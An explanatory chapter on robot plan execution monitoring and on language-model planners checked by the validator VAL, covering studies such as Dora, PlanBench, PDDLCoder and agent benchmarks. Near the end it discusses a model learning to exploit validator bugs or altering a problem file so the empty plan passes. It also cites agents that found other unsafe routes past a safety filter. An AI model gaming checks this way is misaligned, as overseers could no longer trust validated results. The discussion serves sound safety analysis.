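Dora is a mobile robot that Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues (2017), in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, sent to look for a copy of *AI Magazine* in an unfamiliar office. Its planner also invents rooms and objects, but gives each assumption a probability. These come partly from general knowledge, such as an 80% chance that a meeting room contains a magazine. Dora's first plan was:

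| Step | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| assume that the unexplored space leads to a meeting room | 0 | 0.304 |
| assume that this room contains a magazine | 0 | 0.8 |
| drive there | 2 | 1 |
| choose camera positions | 5 | 1 |
| search | 200 | 1 |

The plan costs 207 and works with probability 0.304 · 0.8, or about 24%. To compare plans, the planner minimises

Σ c(aᵢ) + (1 − Π ρ(aᵢ)) · R,

where c(aᵢ) is the cost of a step, ρ(aᵢ) its probability and R the reward for reaching the goal. With R = 1,000, the plan scores 207 + 757 = 964. Dora could also search the room where it started, which had a 24% chance of being a meeting room. That saves the drive but works with probability 0.24 · 0.8, or 19%, so it scores 205 + 808 = 1,013. Dora therefore drives off to explore.

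When the robot reaches the unexplored space and observes it, it updates its probabilities and replans. To search, it switches to a slower planner that accounts for the chance that the camera will fail to detect the magazine. *HTN robot planning in partially observable dynamic environments* (Weser, Off and Zhang, 2010) describes a simpler method used on the service robot TASER. When a fact is missing, the planner adds a step to observe it, predicts the result, and replans if the prediction is wrong.

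Dora worked in two offices, a meeting room and a corridor. It explored the whole area in all seven exploration attempts and identified every room's type in all six attempts at that task, sometimes by asking people. It found the magazine in only 11 of 21 searches, and the successful searches took 22 minutes on average. Dora found the magazine in seven of the 14 searches where it was in the meeting room, as Dora expected, and in four of the seven where it was in an office, which Dora had given a chance of less than 5%. There were too few searches to show whether the wrong expectation made the search harder.

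Of the ten failed searches, two ended with a flat battery and three with perception errors. In the other five, Dora stood still for five minutes while it replanned, which the team counted as a failure. Uncertainty about the room types had made the planning problems too hard to solve quickly.

### Four kinds of failure

Dora and the rescue robot can plan for objects they haven't seen, but only if their models include that type of object. The table below distinguishes this problem from three others that also make a plan fail.

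| Failure | Example | Can a monitor notice it? | Can replanning on the same model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown object | a victim in an unexplored room | yes, if the sensors recognise this type of object | yes, if the model has actions for it |
| effect that the robot can't observe | a mug is not in the gripper, and the camera can't see it | only through indirect signs | only after something has revealed the failure |
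| event that no action explains | a colleague takes the mug from the counter | yes, if the robot looks again | usually, because the planner needs the new state but not its cause |
| wrong action description | the model lists an effect that the action doesn't have | yes, after the action | not reliably, because the planner may choose the same action again |

One failure can belong in several rows. If a colleague puts a chair in the corridor, the chair is an unknown object and its arrival is an event that no action explains. If the robot's navigation software detects an obstacle and finds another path, the robot may get around the chair without identifying it or explaining how it got there.

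An unobservable effect can do more damage than a wrong description, because the robot continues without noticing the problem. If it drives to the kitchen unaware that its gripper is empty, every later step is based on a false state. A wrong description at least produces a mismatch that the robot can detect, though its response may be useless.

### Searching the same room again

Suppose that in Dora's model, the robot knows where the magazine is after searching a room. Dora is in an office, and the magazine is in the meeting room.

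| Round | State before planning | Plan | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in the office, location unknown | search the office | no magazine |
| 2 | in the office, location unknown | search the office | no magazine |
| 3 | in the office, location unknown | search the office | no magazine |

According to this model, searching any room reveals the object's location, so the planner chooses to search the nearest one. This leads to the same loop as with the parcel that was too heavy for the gripper. Hanheide and colleagues describe this problem and how they avoided it.

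In their model, a search reveals the magazine's location only if the magazine is in that room. To use the action, the planner first has to assume that it is there, and an unlikely assumption makes the plan worse. The failed search must also change the probabilities. Suppose Dora starts with a 50% chance for the office, 30% for the meeting room and 20% for a second office, and a search finds a magazine that is in the room 80% of the time. After an unsuccessful search of the first office, the weights are

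0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

Dividing by their sum, 0.6, gives 17%, 50% and 33%. Dora now has a reason to go to the meeting room. If the probabilities had stayed the same, Dora would still have gone back to the first office, even with the corrected action description.

The rescue robot's planner avoids the same loop by recording that the robot has looked in a room. Talamadupula and colleagues note that without this record, the robot would search again for things it had already looked for. In both systems, replanning helps because the failure is recorded in the state, so the planner can produce a different plan from the same set of actions.

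### Explaining a failed search

If Dora has searched every likely room without finding the magazine, it looks for an explanation. It holds the actions it carried out fixed and searches for different assumptions under which they would have produced what it observed. For example, it might assume that the magazine is inside a container in the meeting room.

Hanheide and colleagues require each explanation to include specific facts, such as where the magazine is. This rules out "the location was unknown", which would also account for the failure but adds no fact about the world. To explain failures, they also give the planner more detailed action descriptions. Driving to a place always succeeds in ordinary planning, but in the detailed version it fails if the way is blocked, so "something blocked the way" becomes a possible explanation. Dora uses the detailed descriptions only after a failure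 because they would slow down everyday planning.

Dora's planner explains only the changes that could depend on a different assumption. It skips a change if no action in the model could have produced it, because the cause then lies outside the model. If the planner had to explain every change, it would fail as soon as a colleague moved something.

The team tested this on three of the failed searches and on seven more in which they had hidden the magazine on a shelf in the meeting room. Dora produced explanations for nine of the ten, but the planner ran out of memory on the other. Explanations took up to 76 seconds, for runs of up to 50 actions.

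An explanation could fit the observations and still be wrong. In one run, the magazine was in the second office, but a mapping error kept Dora from entering. It searched the meeting room and concluded that a container was hiding the magazine. In two of the runs with the hidden magazine, it suggested that there was no magazine. The result of nine out of ten therefore measures how often Dora found an explanation consistent with the observations, whether or not that explanation was correct.

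Dora can check some explanations by asking a person, for instance whether the room has a container and whether there is a magazine in it. It fully succeeded in one of the two tests of this ability. It can't plan a check for the claim that an object doesn't exist, and it treats the answers it gets as true.

### A separate model for execution

A robot can sometimes observe an action's effect indirectly, even if the planning model doesn't include how to do so. In *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics*, Konečný, Stock and colleagues (2014) put this knowledge into a second model that only the monitor uses. Their example is a robot waiter that fetches a mug from a counter. Its camera can't reliably show whether the robot is holding the mug, but if the gripper can't close completely, there must be something in it.

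The execution model also requires this reading to start while the robot is picking up the mug and to continue after the action ends.

| Gripper reading | What the monitor concludes |
|---|---|
| never shows an object | the mug stayed on the counter |
| shows an object, then closes before the action ends | the mug slipped out |
| shows an object beyond the end of the action | the grasp succeeded |

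The planning model needs only the effect "holding the mug", so a robot with a different gripper can use the same planning model with a new execution model. But the gripper reading can't distinguish a mug from a vase, so the conclusion in the last row still depends on the robot having reached for the right object.

Timing rules also involve a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting failures quickly. If the model allows an effect to appear at any time after the action, a slow sensor causes no false alarm, but the monitor can never detect that the effect is missing. With a strict limit, the monitor detects the failure sooner but also stops the robot when the sensor is merely late. Konečný and colleagues can set the timing rule separately for each action.

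Konečný and colleagues' system also handles a missing mug without replanning. An ordinary planner chooses a particular mug from its database before the robot can see the counter, and the plan fails if someone has taken that mug. They replace the mug's name with a placeholder for any mug on the counter. When the robot arrives, it looks at the counter, and the executive fills the placeholder with a mug that is there. This works because the model contains the category "mug". It would not help if the counter had only glasses, even if a glass would have done.

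They demonstrated these cases in a simulator with perfect object recognition and reported no success rates. The example shows how the rules distinguish a missed grasp from a dropped mug, but not how often they would succeed with a real gripper.

### Several causes for one symptom

When a robot stops moving, the monitor detects the stop but not its cause. Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher (2003), in *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments*, list several possible causes: the robot's position estimate may be wrong, a person may be in the way, the floor may have a bump that the sensors miss, or someone may have closed a door. Their system tests explanations in a fixed order, starting with the most likely.

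The routine for driving to an office can succeed, report a specific failure (stalled motors, an obstacle or a closed door), or run out of time. The time limit catches failures that nobody listed, but it gives the planner no information about what to avoid next time.

Faults inside the robot can be even harder to see. Coruhlu (2021), in *Explainable Robotic Plan Execution Monitoring under Partial Observability*, looks for the smallest set of broken parts that would explain the observations, and prefers the most probable among equally small sets. New observations can change the diagnosis. Suppose a robot is sent to fetch a cup and the cup doesn't arrive. Its arm or its wheels could be broken, and the program first diagnoses a broken arm. If the arm then lifts a plate, the program can change the diagnosis to broken wheels and assign the next delivery to another robot. Without this revision,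 the planner would keep relying on the broken wheels and avoid using an arm that works.

The new plan differs from the old one because the diagnosis adds a fact that the planner can use. But Coruhlu's hypotheses are about the robot's parts. If a chair is blocking the robot and no sensor detects it, the program could diagnose broken wheels even though the wheels work.

### Recovery over long deployments

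A robot that works outdoors for weeks will meet many small problems, and calling a person for each would defeat its purpose. In *Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, Bohne and Kisliuk (2023) divide problems into those the robot notices and solves, those it notices and reports, and those it doesn't notice. Their system for a plant-inspection robot is designed to move as many problems as possible out of the last group.

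While the robot carries out its plan, separate monitors check for problems such as a lost connection, a failed sensor or bad weather. If the battery drains too quickly but the robot can still reach its base, it interrupts the plan, recharges and continues. If it can't get back, it calls an operator and shuts down.

Many of the recovery routines are simple, such as waiting, restarting a component, moving slightly, or trying again. Repeating the failed action was useless in the magazine example because the magazine stayed where it was, but outdoors the satellite signal may return or an animal may walk away, so the same action can succeed the second time. A recovery routine therefore needs a limit on repetitions, after which it tries something else or calls for help.

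Bohne and Kisliuk tested the system in ten simulated runs of five hours each, with an artificial problem about every 21 minutes. Eight runs finished. In the other two, the robot couldn't dock at its charging station, and the monitors correctly reported this. On average, 95.89% of the responses were as expected. The errors included false alarms about the robot's position and two missed faults, both involving a mismatch between wheel and satellite measurements of distance.

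These results are encouraging for known problems, but the test conditions were favourable because the artificial faults came from the same list the monitors had been built to detect. All ten runs also used the same random seed to select the faults. To simulate bad weather, the simulator only sent a message that the weather was bad. Bohne and Kisliuk excluded real simulator problems that the monitors had correctly detected from the results, because these were not part of the planned tests. The tests did not measure how the system would respond to a fault missing from its list.

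### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and returns text. After each step, a monitor can send it a camera image with a question such as "Is the mug in the gripper?" The monitor can also check at regular intervals that a condition still holds, with a question such as "Is the path to the door clear?" Developers don't have to write a separate recognition program for each type of object.

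With questions like these, the model replaces the sensor, but the monitor still checks only the conditions someone thought to ask about.

A more open question, such as "Has anything gone wrong?", might catch failures that are not on the list, such as the plant that the parcel robot knocked over. But the model then has to judge what counts as wrong, and a colleague may have put the plant on the floor to water it. The model's answer can also depend on the wording of the question and the angle of the camera, whereas a logical test of "plant upright" always gives the same answer for the same facts.

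A vision-language model can help most with unknown objects and unexplained events, if they are visible. When the gripper hides a mug from view, the gripper's own reading may be better evidence. If an action description is wrong, the model may detect that the action failed, but the planner will repeat the action unless the model's answer changes the state or the description.

Even a small error rate matters if the monitor asks often. Suppose a delivery takes ten minutes, the monitor asks a question every five seconds, and the model raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 120 questions is

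1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 deliveries fail and the monitor catches 45 of them. It also interrupts about 665 of the 950 successful deliveries, so only 6% of the interrupted deliveries have a real problem. If it runs only five checks per delivery, one after each step, it interrupts about 47 successful ones. Assuming it still catches 45 failures, about half of the interruptions are justified. But if a mug slips out early in a long drive, the monitor then doesn't detect it until the drive is over.

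The monitor could wait for two alarms in a row before stopping the robot. This removes many isolated errors, but two pictures taken five seconds apart may look almost the same, so the model may make the same mistake twice. Waiting for the second picture also delays the response by five seconds. If the model needs another two seconds to answer and the robot moves at half a metre per second, the robot travels 3.5 metres between the first alarming picture and the stop. That distance may be acceptable when the problem is a missing magazine, but not when a person is in the robot's path.

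These figures are invented, but they show why a detection rate alone is not enough to judge such a monitor. A monitor that always answers "something is wrong" would have a perfect detection rate. Test results also need to include false alarms per hour of normal work, the delay before the robot stops, and performance on objects and failures that the developers didn't use when choosing the questions.

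Designers can limit the damage from wrong answers by using fast, simple checks for conditions that must stop the robot, such as contact with an obstacle, and letting answers to open questions only pause it or call a person. This keeps some of the benefit of open questions without triggering an emergency stop for every doubtful answer.

The planner also has to be able to use the answer. If the dog from the first section lies down in the doorway, a vision-language model may correctly answer "a dog is blocking the door", but the parcel model has no fact for dogs. The modeller could add a "doorway blocked" fact and make a clear doorway a precondition of go. The planner would then stop sending the robot through the blocked doorway and report that no plan exists. If the monitor doesn't query the vision-language model about the doorway again, the robot will keep waiting after the dog has left.

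## Language models as planners with external validators

A vision-language model can help a robot notice that a plan has gone wrong, and a language model can also write the plan. Asked how a robot should move a parcel to the next room, it may answer that the robot should open the door, pick up the parcel, go through, and put the parcel down. Unlike the planners in the earlier sections, it doesn't need a domain model listing the robot's actions with their preconditions and effects, because it has learned from its training text how such tasks usually go.

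A classical planner tests preconditions while it searches, so if it returns an invalid plan, its code has a bug. A language model writes a plan as text, with no guarantee that each action's preconditions hold. Invalid plans are therefore common, and every plan needs to be validated. But the validator VAL needs a domain model, so somebody still has to write one, even though the language model could generate plans without it.

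### Propose, check, try again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed using language models only as a source of candidate plans and leaving the verdict to external verifiers. With VAL as the verifier, the loop works like this:

1. The language model receives the task and proposes a plan.
2. A program converts the text into PDDL actions.
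3. VAL runs the actions through the domain model.
4. If the plan is valid, the loop ends. Otherwise, the program adds the first failing step and its unmet preconditions to the prompt, and the language model tries again.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, the loop gives up.

For the parcel, three rounds might look like this:

| Round | Proposed plan | VAL's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick, open, go, drop | step 2, open: "hand empty" is false |
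| 2 | pick, drop, open, go, drop | step 5, drop: "parcel in hand" is false |
| 3 | open, pick, go, drop | valid |

In round 2, the robot mistakenly leaves room A without the parcel, but the plan doesn't fail until the next step, when the robot has nothing to drop. VAL's message identifies the step that fails, and the language model has to work out which earlier step to change.

Any plan this loop returns is valid under the domain model, provided VAL works correctly. The loop may also end without a plan, because the language model can repeat a faulty plan or replace one mistake with another. If no plan exists, the loop runs until it reaches its limit, which doesn't prove that the task is impossible. A classical planner can prove this by searching every reachable state without finding a plan.

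*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reports that, in earlier work, a sound external verifier improved language models' plans, while the simpler approach of having the model check its own plans made them worse.

The external check also has to test the right properties of a plan. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) describes a similar loop for industrial maintenance, but its validator tests only a plan's form, such as whether the steps have consecutive numbers and each depends only on earlier ones. With one language model, this raised the share of well-formed plans from 69.5% to 100%. A check of this kind would accept the plan pick, open, go, drop because it is well formed.

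The loop normally discards its corrections once it has found a plan, but Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, keep them. A verifier finds the first faulty step in each practice problem, and a program adds the correct answer for that step to the prompt for all later problems. In a small grid with walls, the language model DeepSeek V3 reached the goal without breaking a rule in 89% of tests after 60 practice problems, compared with 45% for the best of the other methods tested. Prompts with complete solutions to similar problems used ten times as much text and succeeded in only 9% of tests. Kumar and Cohen's method uses no verifier after the practice phase, so the 11% of plans that fail go undetected.

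### From PlanBench to the models of 2026

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. The models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the problems used disguised names. In a disguised version of the parcel problem, open(door) might become a7(o3), and "hand empty" might become p2. The states and valid plans stay the same, so a classical planner has as much work as before, but a language model can no longer draw on what it has learned about doors and hands.

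Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured this effect by renaming the facts in Blocksworld problems step by step. The share of a language model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with every name replaced. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed and inapplicable actions.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. They used eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, with 45 new problems in each. The language models received the PDDL files and could not use any tools. The researchers checked every plan with VAL and discarded those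 that failed. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
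| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, so by this measure the best language model has caught up with the best classical planners. The results varied widely between domains, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 Childsnack problems, compared with 31 for the best classical planner, but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

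Gemini's reasoning traces show that, despite the random names, it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. If this explained its score, we would expect a much larger loss in the four domains it never recognised, but the loss was seven problems in each group of four domains.

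Results from 2025 and 2026 on the small disguised Blocksworld problems vary widely. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 600 of PlanBench's problems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved none, GPT-5.2 solved 6.2%, Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and GLM-5 solved 82.0%. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 97.0%, although a language model judged the answers instead of VAL. Studies differ in their prompts and settings, so a model's score in one is a poor guide to its score in another.

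Language models also need much more computing power for each plan. The classical planners typically needed seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 takes over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Any valid plan counted as a solution to these problems, but Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

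### Who writes the model

In all the tests with VAL so far, people wrote the domain model and the language model only generated plans. Language models can also write the domain model, the part that takes human experts the most time.

| Who writes the model | Who plans | What happens if the language model believes that a robot can open a door with a full hand |
|---|---|---|
| people | language model | it proposes pick, open, go, drop, and VAL rejects the plan |
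| language model | classical planner | it omits the empty-hand condition, the planner may return pick, open, go, drop, and VAL accepts the plan |
| language model | language model | the same mistake can enter both the model and the plan, and VAL accepts the plan |

The outcome in the second row depends partly on luck. Under the faulty model, the sequence open, pick, go, drop is also a valid four-step plan, and the planner might return that one instead. The robot would then deliver the parcel, and nobody would notice the missing condition until the planner chose the other order for a later problem.

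An error in the opposite direction is easier to find. Suppose the language model omits the effect of the open action that makes "door open" true. The door can then never become open, and the planner reports that no plan exists. Many systems pass this report back to the language model and ask it to repair the file. It could correctly add the missing effect, or it could delete "door open" from the preconditions of go. Either change makes the problem solvable, and VAL accepts the resulting plan. But after the second change the plan is pick, go, drop, and the robot drives into a closed door. A loop that stops as soon as the planner finds a plan therefore favors repairs that remove conditions, even correct ones.

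### Correct syntax and correct meaning

Jiang and colleagues tested how often syntactically correct problem files written by language models are also usable. Each model received a domain model and a plain-language description of a task, and wrote the problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. All of the original problems had solutions. The table shows the percentage of files with correct syntax and, among those, the percentage for which a planner found a plan. The last two columns show the results after the researchers trained the models on correct files and let them revise their answers using the planner's error reports.

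| Model | Correct syntax | Planner finds a plan | Correct syntax after training and repair | Planner finds a plan after training and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3 | 9.7 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.1 | 24.8 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84.6 | 32.4 | 90.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9 | 37.5 | 79.0 | 37.6 |

The gap between the first two columns shows why a syntax check is weak evidence that a file is correct. A typical faulty file described the truck, the package and the destination correctly but left out the road between two places. These are small models, and better ones make fewer mistakes.

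A solvable file can still describe the wrong task. If the parcel starts in A and the language model writes "parcel in A" as the goal, the empty plan solves the problem. Checking whether the file has the right meaning requires comparing it with a description that someone else has written. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into PDDL had the right meaning.

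*PDDLCoder* uses such a comparison to test a system in which a language model writes both the domain model and the problem file. The language model receives a short description of the task and the names of the actions, but must infer their preconditions and effects. It can edit its files, call VAL to check the syntax, and call a classical planner. At the end, a simulator with its own hand-written domain model runs the plan. The language model never receives the simulator's results, so it can't adjust its files to them.

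The test had 106 problems from four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. The following results all use the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash. In the last two rows, the model plans without a classical planner. With ISR-LLM, it first writes a PDDL description and later checks its own plan. With chain of thought, it only reasons in text before answering.

| Method | Invalid syntax | No plan found | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
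|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 (34.9%) |
| ISR-LLM | – | – | 32 | 74 (69.8%) |
| chain of thought | – | – | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |

Two older systems that write PDDL did worse than a language model that plans directly, without first modelling the problem, mainly because their PDDL had syntax errors. But with chain of thought, the language model solved no problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test.

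The fourth column contains the plans that a validator using the generated model would have accepted. For PDDLCoder with DeepSeek, these were 9 of the 104 plans. With Qwen 3.6, a smaller language model, they were 49 of 60. In both cases the planner had worked correctly, and the error was in the generated model.

PDDLCoder catches some of these errors with another call to the language model, which is given the finished plan and the original description but not the generated PDDL files. In one domain, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs, and the generated models often let it pull out a ring from underneath another. The description doesn't rule this out, but a reader who imagines the pegs can see the problem. Without the additional check, PDDLCoder's success rate in this domain fell from 93.3% to 40%, and the number of failing plans across all four domains rose from 9 to 28. In the Tower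 of Hanoi domain, the success rate was higher without the check, at 85% instead of 75%, but each configuration ran only once, so this difference of two problems out of 20 may be chance.

This reader works from a second description of the task, but it is also a language model, so it can overlook the same errors as the modeller.

Whether a classical planner is worth adding depends on the language model. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write PDDL files, repair them using VAL's reports, and pass them to a planner. On PlanBench's disguised Blocksworld problems, this raised its score from 33.3% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, already at 97.0%, rose only to 97.3%. On problems about arranging meetings and trips, the planner made no clear difference for either model.

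### Agents tested against hidden models

Many language models now work as agents, which take actions one at a time, using the result of each to choose the next. Such an agent combines the planner, the executive and the execution monitor in one program. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a test of how well agents do these three jobs.

The 50 tasks were written in PDDL, ten in each of five domains. GPT-5 translated them into plain language, and people checked the translations. Three of the domains are standard: Blocksworld, Logistics, and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The other two, assigning network traffic to servers and assigning patients to hospital beds, were new. Two tasks in each domain have no solution, and the shortest solutions to the other 40 range from 2 to 63 actions. The agents saw only the plain-language versions, while VAL checked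 every action against the hidden PDDL model.

In the offline setting, a language model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online setting, an agent could look up the rules, inspect the current state, or act. An inapplicable action ended the attempt immediately because it could be dangerous in a real system. Four language models made 1,800 attempts in total, using six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online.

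The online version was never harder than the offline one. For a task whose shortest plan has L actions, the agent could make

max(20, 3L)

calls. Four calls were enough to look up the whole task, and submitting the result took one more. If the parcel problem had been one of the tasks, an agent would have had 20 calls. It could have looked up the task, worked out the whole plan, and carried it out in 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 calls. With an inspection before every action, it would have needed 13. An agent that does worse online than the same language model does offline can't blame the environment.

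All four models did worse online. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each one solved with its best method.

| Model | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 12.5 |

Unmet preconditions, as in the plan "pick, open, go, drop", caused 89% of the failures offline and 84% online. Executable plans that missed the goal were much rarer.

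The agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. In 58% of the attempts in which an agent took any action, it never inspected the state. The lack of inspection can't fully explain the drop, since the offline planners couldn't inspect the state either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

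Two of the agent designs were meant to improve on the basic one. In the first, the language model wrote itself short lessons after malformed commands, but this didn't raise the success rate for any model. The second added a critic, a second call to the same language model that could reject an action before the agent carried it out. The critic had the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state. Unmet preconditions ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. Each proposal the critic rejected used up a call, so 15% of attempts ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without the critic.

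The language models did even worse on tasks without a solution, recognising them in only 32 of 360 attempts. More than half of the correct offline answers came from a single task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. The models declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

The prompting methods made less difference than the choice of language model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 57.5% to 77.5%, but with 40 tasks and so many comparisons, a difference of less than 25 points could be due to chance. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial plans in parallel, used about 22 times as much text as a direct question and lowered the score for three of the four models.

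The study's main limitation is the age of its models. The researchers deliberately chose language models not trained for long reasoning, because the prompting methods were designed for such models. The results therefore provide little evidence about models like Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination also ran only once per task. Ending the attempt after the first inapplicable action put online agents at a disadvantage, since they might have recovered from an error message. Nothing unexpected happened in the simulations, so inspecting the state could only correct errors in an agent's own record of it. The study therefore doesn't test how agents respond to unexpected changes, such as someone shutting a door.

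Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend putting a validator between the agent and the world to block inapplicable actions. This would give the agent another chance after each mistake, though they leave open whether it would use that chance well. A study described by Dantas and colleagues, of agents that handle transactions for customers, gives some reason for doubt. A filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is only one study, and it concerned safety rules rather than preconditions.

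### VAL's verdict as a reward

In all these systems, VAL checks plans after training. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues used its verdicts to train the language model itself in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (January 2026). They started with Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, and 40,000 problems from ten competition domains, each with a plan from a classical planner. After three passes through the data in ordinary training, where the model learns to reproduce these plans, 82.9% of its plans for new problems in the same domains were valid.

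The other method first trained the language model with one ordinary pass through the data, because an untrained planner would almost never have received a reward. The model then wrote several plans for each problem, and VAL's report determined each plan's reward.

| VAL's result | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| valid plan | 1.0 | open, pick, go, drop |
| all actions applicable, goal not reached | 0.1 | open |
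| unmet precondition | −0.1 | pick, open, go, drop |
| syntax error or other failure | 0 | unreadable text |

The training method compares each reward with the average reward for the same problem. For the first three examples in the table, the average is (1 + 0.1 − 0.1) / 3, or about 0.33. The valid plan's reward is 0.67 above the average, so the language model becomes more likely to write similar plans and less likely to write ones like the other two. Any valid plan earns the full reward, so the language model no longer has to copy a particular one.

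Before training with VAL's rewards, 51.9% of the plans were valid. This rose to 80.1% after half a pass, then fell to 78.1% by the end of the pass. The method took fewer passes than ordinary training but no less time, because each pass took about five times as long.

Results in individual domains again varied widely around the average. Compared with three passes of ordinary training on the same compact plan format, the rewards raised the share of valid plans in Blocksworld from 4% to 92% and lowered it in the Parking domain from 62% to 14%.

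The researchers then tested the language model on 500 problems from two domains that it had not seen in training. None of its plans was valid, with either training method. The syntax was correct and most actions were applicable, but the plans kept looping without getting closer to the goal. The same thing happened after ordinary training without rewards, so the reward of 0.1 for harmless plans that don't reach the goal can't be the only cause.

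This result comes from one tiny language model, with ten training domains and two unfamiliar ones, so it may not apply to larger systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with random names suggest that some larger systems can plan in domains they don't recognise. Still, the result shows that a high rate of valid plans in familiar domains is no evidence of planning ability elsewhere, even when VAL scored the plans.

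Training a language model against a validator can also make the validator's approval weaker evidence that a plan is valid, because the model may learn to exploit the validator's bugs. An ordinary planner isn't trained on VAL's verdicts, so it triggers VAL's bugs only by accident. One such bug made VAL confuse robot ra in room b with robot r in room ab. If a language model in training writes a plan that VAL wrongly accepts because of this bug, the plan earns the full reward, and the model becomes more likely to write similar plans. Belcamino and colleagues report no such case, and it may never arise with ordinary object names. A simple precaution would be to train with VAL and test with a validator not used in training, such as the formally verified one.

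Using a different validator helps only against bugs in VAL. Both validators accept a plan that leaves the door open, and the reward does not train the language model to avoid such plans.

The risk is greater if the language model also writes the problem file. It could then earn the full reward for the parcel problem by listing the parcel as already in room B, which makes the empty plan valid. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by training on pairs of files. The preferred file is always the correct original, and the rejected file is an altered copy that either has no solution or leads to a much worse plan. An altered copy with the parcel already in room B would never appear among the rejected files, because it has a solution and its plan is shorter than the original.

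## Perseverance: drive plans written by a language model and checked in simulation

VAL can check a language model's plan for the parcel because somebody has written down all the actions and the facts they depend on, but nobody has a comparable model of the ground on Mars. In December 2025, the language model Claude planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers at JPL simulated the plans and compared them with photographs of the ground before sending the plans to the rover.

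### Why nobody steers the rover

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the positions of the planets, according to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026). During the December drives, the planets were 362 million kilometres apart, so a signal took about 20 minutes. On 10 December, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. Even with an unbroken connection, if a driver on Earth had seen a hazard in a picture and sent a stop command, it would have reached the rover about 40 minutes after the picture was taken. At its average speed that day, the rover would have covered about 65 metres in that time.

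Operators therefore send the commands for each drive in advance and see the result later. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) outlines the daily routine. The team reviews proposed activities and simulation results on a timeline, and agrees on a plan that is safe for the rover and useful to the scientists. Engineers then translate the plan into commands, usually for one sol (a Martian day). For a drive, specialists called rover planners study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

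The planners also decide when the rover must abandon a drive. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) lists some of their settings: zones the rover may not enter, a maximum wheel slip, a time limit, and thresholds for motor currents and suspension angles. These work like the conditions in an execution monitor. Shakey's monitor derived its conditions from the plan, whereas rover planners use their judgement to set limits for the terrain ahead.

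### MAPGEN and the earlier rovers

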